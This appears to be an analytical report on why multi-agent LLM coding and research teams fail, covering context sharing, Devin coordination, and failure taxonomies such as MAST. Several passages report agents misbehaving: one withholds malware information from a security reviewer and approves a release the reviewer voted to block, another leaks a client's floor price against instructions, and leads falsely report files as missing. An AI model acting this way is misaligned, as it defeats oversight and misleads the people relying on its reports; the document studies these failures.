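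Giving both subagents the full conversation would help, but Yan argues that it would not solve the problem, because subagents working in parallel still can't see each other's decisions about style or which existing functions to use. Yan therefore recommends that one subagent finish before the next one starts, and that the next one receive everything the first did. But the record keeps growing until it no longer fits in the model's context window. Cognition trained a separate model to pick out the important parts, but this also restricts what gets passed on and can lose details.

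ParallACT supports the advice to work in sequence, at least for tasks that conflict. Its results when agents saw the edit history give less support to the idea that seeing more of the record is always better. But the full trace Yan proposes would also include the user's request, which the edit history left out, so the experiment did not test the whole proposal.

Mediratta and colleagues tested an arrangement close to the Flappy Bird one. A main agent received both requirements and had to delegate each to a subagent rather than write code itself. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 58% of contradictory tasks and 77% of complementary ones, slightly below the 62% and 86% it achieved as a single agent. The other three models' average success fell further, from 60% to 46% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones. A strong coordinator that knows all the requirements can apparently avoid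 most of the misunderstandings Yan describes, at least when there are only two requirements.

A coordinator can also cause misunderstandings by writing poor instructions. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* quotes an example from Anthropic's research system. When the lead agent only asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In that system, a single agent writes the final report, so there is no need to merge text from several writers.

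### What developers of larger teams have reported since

Cognition has since changed its position. In March 2026 it introduced a feature that lets one Devin coordinate several others, each on its own virtual machine. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) argues that an agent loses focus when it handles too much in one session, which is almost the opposite of Yan's earlier reasoning. Each new Devin therefore gets a clean start and a narrow job. The coordinator assigns the work, resolves conflicts and can read a complete record of each Devin's work.

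Most of the jobs Cognition suggests for this feature divide easily, such as checking every page of a website or auditing separate software packages. In some, several Devins change code at once, for example to replace one set of icons with another, but the company recommends splitting these jobs into independent pieces. The feature therefore suits tasks in which agents have little to tell each other.

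On April 22, Cognition (2026) announced that the situation had changed in the ten months since Yan's post. Its advice is still cautious and describes a narrower class of systems that work, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes the code. For example, one agent can review another's work without creating a second version that someone has to merge.

ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, 58% of them severe. Coordinators with teams of agents also handle jobs that last a week, but Cognition still finds it hard to train models to delegate and communicate well. The bug count shows that a second reader is useful, but it doesn't show how well several agents would do writing the same code.

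Other developers have coding agents pass information in writing. *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes a small web application built by three subagents. One writes the database code, another writes the rules for checking users' input, and each saves a report to a file. The third reads both reports before connecting the parts. Unlike the handoffs in ParallACT, these reports let an agent explain its decisions as well as pass on its code, though the quality of the explanation depends on how well the agent writes the report.

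A project can also change from one kind of task to the other as it progresses. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini reported on a team of agents that built a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. AI Engineer's *Multi-agent systems* recounts that the compiler at first failed many unrelated tests, so each agent could fix a different bug. When the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system, they all hit the same obstacle, duplicated each other's work and made conflicting changes. The guide concludes that how a team tests its program can determine whether each agent has separate work to do.

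How much this matters depends on how often real coding tasks conflict. Epoch AI says in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* that teams of agents bring large gains only when a task splits into parts that need little shared context. It believes that most economically important tasks can be divided this way, but calls the share an open problem. CooperBench and ParallACT cannot show how often real tasks conflict, because their creators deliberately chose features and requirements that were likely to clash. To find out, researchers could take the changes developers make to a large project over several months and count how many pairs pass their tests separately but fail when merged.

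## Do failure taxonomies show that lost context is the cause?

Benchmarks built around private facts, such as ParallACT, cannot show how often missing information causes failures in ordinary use. To build a failure taxonomy, researchers instead collect records of agent teams at work, note what went wrong in each and sort the problems into types. Context is lost when information exists somewhere in the system but does not reach, or stay with, the agent that needs it. If this were the main cause of failure, we might expect the types that describe it to be among the most common.

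Failures labeled as lost context are fairly rare in MAST, the best-known taxonomy. But annotators can only label what they notice, and a team can fail because it lacks a fact without anyone noticing that the fact is missing.

### The making of MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven open-source frameworks for running teams of agents. Annotators read about 150 traces, which are complete logs of what the agents wrote and did, from five of the frameworks. They started without a fixed list of errors, described each problem they saw, and grouped the descriptions until new traces showed no new types of failure. This gave 14 failure modes in three categories: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

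Three annotators then tested whether they would apply the labels in the same way. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two annotators agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so annotators who marked everything "absent" would agree most of the time.

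Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between annotators using MAST, based on ten traces. On an earlier set of five traces, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators then rewrote the definitions and reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five. The reported figure is the average of those two scores.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the remaining traces, using the definitions and some examples. In a test against the annotators' final labels, it found 77% of the problems they found, and 83% of the problems it reported were also on their list. The October 2025 version of the dataset contains 1,642 traces.

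### How common the missing-information modes are

Five of the 14 modes concern information that an agent lacked or did not use. The table gives each mode's share of all problems recorded in three successive versions of the study.

| Failure mode | What happens | March 2025 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier point | 2.36% | 3.33% | 2.80% |
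| Conversation reset | A conversation restarts for no good reason, which can erase progress | 5.50% | 2.33% | 2.20% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information instead of asking | 2.09% | 11.65% | 6.80% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not share something important that it knows | 6.02% | 1.66% | 0.85% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 4.71% | 0.17% | 1.90% |
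| All five | | 20.68% | 19.14% | 14.55% |

In the latest version, the five modes make up about a seventh of the recorded problems. Only lost history, resets and withholding clearly count as lost context, and together they account for 5.85% of the recorded problems. When an agent ignores input, it has received the information but failed to integrate it. An agent that fails to ask for clarification may need a fact that a colleague has, or one that the user never provided.

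The other nine modes account for the remaining 85%. In the April version, the most common were repeating a step (17.1%), taking actions that did not match one's own reasoning (14.0%) and disobeying the task's requirements (11.0%). For example, the framework ChatDev received a request for a version of Wordle with a new word every day. Its agents wrote a program with a small fixed list of words, and did so again even when the prompt explicitly ruled out a fixed list. The requirement was in the prompt, so a better channel between the agents would probably not have helped.

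Cemri and colleagues illustrate withholding with a failed login. A supervisor agent gave a phone agent an email address and a password to log in to an app. The phone agent opened the app's documentation, which stated that the username was the account's phone number. It tried the email address anyway, and the app rejected it. The phone agent told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for the right ones, without mentioning that the username had to be a phone number. The supervisor did not ask what was wrong with the old ones, and the attempts kept failing.

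This failure fits several labels. The phone agent withheld a fact, it had ignored that fact when it used the email address, and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification. Nothing restricted their messages. One more sentence from the phone agent or a question from the supervisor might have solved the problem.

### How far to trust the shares

The percentages are shares of recorded problems, not of failed runs, and a run can have several problems. For example, if failed runs averaged three recorded problems each, up to 44% of those runs could have at least one of the five modes.

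The shares have also changed a lot between versions. Withholding fell from 6.02% to 0.85%, while failure to ask for clarification rose more than fivefold and then fell by about two-fifths. A change in the collection of traces could explain much of this. Each framework tends to fail in its own way, so adding runs from one changes the overall shares even if no agent behaves differently. In the April version, agents in AppWorld often stopped too early, while those in OpenManus tended to repeat steps. At least one later paper, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026), still quotes the April shares for the three categories.

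Labelling errors could also distort the smallest shares. In the test of o1, about 17% of the labels it assigned were not given by the annotators. If such errors were spread evenly over the 14 modes, each mode would receive about 1.2% of all labels by mistake, which is more than the share for withholding. The judge also missed some real problems, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Other LLM judges have similar trouble. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, reports that several judges disagreed about the detailed causes of failures even when they had the same inputs and definitions.

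### Why a rare label can hide a common cause

In most of the tasks behind MAST, agents had little private information to withhold. ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote simple programs such as chess and sudoku, AG2 solved mathematics problems, HyperAgent repaired open-source software and OpenManus answered general-knowledge questions. The agents had different roles, but the task description or shared files usually contained what they needed.

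AppWorld comes closest to an information-pooling task. Its supervisor directs agents that each specialize in one service, such as Gmail or Spotify, and the login failure happened there. An average over all the frameworks is a poor guide to such systems. For example, if a tenth of the recorded problems came from tasks with private facts, and all the withholding happened in those tasks, withholding would make up 8.5% of the problems there instead of 0.85%. In CooperBench, where agents have private facts, the researchers attributed 26% of the failures they read to missing information.

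Missing facts are also harder to spot than repeated steps. If the evacuation team chooses West City because agent 2 never mentions the dam, the transcript still looks sensible. To label this as withholding, an annotator would have to read agent 2's private instructions, notice the dam and connect it with the river level that agent 1 reported. An annotator who did less might record a failure to check the answer, which would be accurate but would omit the fact that could have changed the group's decision.

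Cemri and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that failures with different causes can look alike in a trace. When an agent acts without a piece of information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the information may have dropped out of a long conversation. These causes call for different repairs.

### What happens when the documents are private

A taxonomy built from tasks with private facts gives different results. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service and negotiations. Each agent worked for a separate principal, the person or organization it represented, and had its own documents, tools and passwords. No agent could complete the task alone. The agents used 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

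The agents could look up their colleagues in a directory and message them, but lead agents often contacted no one. In the legal scenarios, the researchers varied whether the assignment named the colleague that held the missing documents. Leads mostly made contact when the assignment named the colleague, and mostly sent no messages when they had to work out whom to ask. Among the leads that ran on OpenAI's Codex, 46 sent no messages, and none of those 46 mentioned the agents in the directory.

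Some leads then reported that the documents did not exist or that nobody had provided them. In an antitrust case, a lead listed an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet as "not provided". Two colleagues in its directory had these files, but it had contacted neither. In another case, a lead wrote a report on zoning rules without their text, which the only other agent had. A customer-service coordinator blamed a marketing agent for not supplying a record that the coordinator had never requested.

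Even when agents communicated, facts did not always reach the agent that needed them. One coordinator obtained a legal record with the conditions for a discount but never passed it to the agent that had to enter the decision. Other coordinators submitted their work before colleagues had replied, and this became more common as teams grew.

These failures fit the view that agents make poor use of the channels they have. An open channel and a directory were not enough to get a lead agent to look for a missing file, but a sentence in the assignment often was. The researchers changed that sentence and compared the results, which gives better evidence about cause than a count of failure labels would.

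The study does not show how much the missing files harmed the work. The leads in the antitrust and zoning cases scored 0.75 and 0.91 out of 1, because a lead could meet many of the scoring criteria using only its own files. Teams that reached every specialist tended to score higher, but much of this difference reflected which system the lead ran on. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a fair test needs criteria that the lead cannot meet alone. They also caution that the study shows which failures occur, not how often they occur.

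The researchers' records of what each agent did show how messages can mislead an annotator. In one test, an agent had web access but concluded that it did not, because its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests. It never tried another route and told the lead that it could not look up the answer. From the messages alone, the team seems to have had no way to find the information. The researchers knew otherwise because they had set up the agent's access, and another agent with the same access found the answer in a different run.

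When agents act for different principals, withholding information can also be right. One seller's agent revealed the lowest price its client would accept, although its instructions forbade this. In a software release, by contrast, an agent refused to tell a security reviewer whether a file contained a malicious package, which the reviewer needed to know. The reviewer voted to block the release, but the agent approved it anyway. Even if the agent had answered, the release might still have gone ahead, because the reviewer's vote was not binding.

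Shekkizhar and colleagues compared their 20 failure modes with MAST's. MAST's modes for lost history and conversation resets have no counterpart in their list, because each agent keeps its own context. MAST has no mode for wrongly declaring a colleague's file missing. The measured frequency of lost context therefore depends partly on which kinds a taxonomy includes.

### Failed corrections and premature consensus

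*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which three to seven agents usually answered the same question. The agents used models with downloadable weights and got 3,543 of 7,300 tasks wrong, across medicine, finance, programming and other subjects. The taxonomy covers the 3,211 wrong runs that lasted more than one round.

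An LLM summarized each failed run and suggested labels, which the researchers then grouped using other models and some manual editing. A run could receive any number of labels. In a check on 200 runs, the automatic labels matched those of human annotators fairly well, scoring 0.84 out of 1 for the detailed failure types.

| Type of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The group did not recover from an error or use a correction | 94.9% |
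| The group agreed or decided in a faulty way | 83.4% |
| Agents did not find the needed evidence or misapplied it | 22.3% |
| Roles or access rights left information missing or coordination poor | 12.2% |
| Agents ignored a tool's result or other evidence, or did not share it | 9.3% |
| Poor information sharing | 0.9% |

"Poor information sharing" applied to only 29 runs. This count doesn't measure how often missing information matters, because several labels in the taxonomy cover that problem. The agents in these debates also had few private facts to share.

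The top two figures are less informative than they look. All the runs ended with a wrong answer after more than one round, so no group had recovered from its error in time, and an annotator could apply the most common label to almost any of them. A group that agreed on a wrong answer could also seem to have agreed too early. If the evacuation team never heard about the dam and settled on West City, "premature consensus" would be a fair description, but the missing fact would still be the reason they agreed.

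Of 500 successful runs, 91.2% contained at least one error. Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus in 20% of successful runs and 71% of failed ones, while errors in using tools or evidence were about equally common in both. They conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them.

However, they had labelled the two sets of runs differently. The prompt for the failed runs implied that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for the successful ones did not reveal the outcome. They later collected 152 pairs of debates, one right and one wrong on the same question, and had a model label all of them without being shown the outcomes. It labelled 134 of the 304 debates as having premature consensus, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. The definition of premature consensus was slightly stricter this time, but the result suggests that much of the earlier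 difference came from the labelling or from the choice of questions.

The labels were also somewhat unstable. When the model labelled the debates for premature consensus twice, the two sets of labels agreed on 81.2% of debates (kappa = 0.62).

### Changing the system instead of labelling it

Pitre and colleagues also compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, giving agents a way to retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did assigning roles or adding a supervisor.

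Retrieval prevented about half of the failures, including many that the researchers would otherwise have labelled as premature consensus, so the groups had often lacked evidence. A designer who had only the labels would probably not have predicted this, because errors with tools and evidence were no more common in failed runs than in successful ones, and failed runs with retrieval had a higher proportion of consensus errors than failed runs without it.

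Retrieval brought in facts from outside the team, so this comparison does not measure how much restricting messages hurts performance. An experiment that measured this would need to keep the agents' facts the same and change only what they can tell each other. For example, Li and colleagues forced every agent to disclose its facts, which added evidence to the discussion without giving the team any new facts.

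Cemri and colleagues added a step to ChatDev that checked programs against the overall goal of the task, and success rose by 15.6 percentage points with the same model and prompts. Such a check can catch an error whether it came from a missing fact, a misunderstanding or careless programming, so the gain doesn't show why the programs were wrong.

A more specific test would start from failed runs that lacked a known fact. An experimenter could return to the point just before the decision and let the agents continue several times with that fact inserted as a message and several times without it. The runs without the message are needed because LLM agents may succeed on a second attempt by chance. If 25% of the runs without the message and 65% of those with it succeeded, the message would have raised success by 40 percentage points. A third set of runs could receive a message repeating a fact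 every agent already knows, to check whether any interruption would make the agents reconsider.

This would show the value of restoring a missing message, but only in runs that failed. A designer considering a restriction also needs to know how often teams succeed without the messages it would block. The experimenter could find out by deleting those messages from successful runs and letting the agents continue. A taxonomy of failed runs cannot answer that question because it leaves out every run in which a fact went missing and the team still chose correctly.

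Taxonomies can still help an experimenter decide what to change. The false reports of missing files, for instance, suggest a test in which a program asks every agent in the directory for a file before the lead may declare it unavailable. If the finished work improves on criteria that the lead could not have met alone, then the lead's failure to ask had been making the team's work worse.
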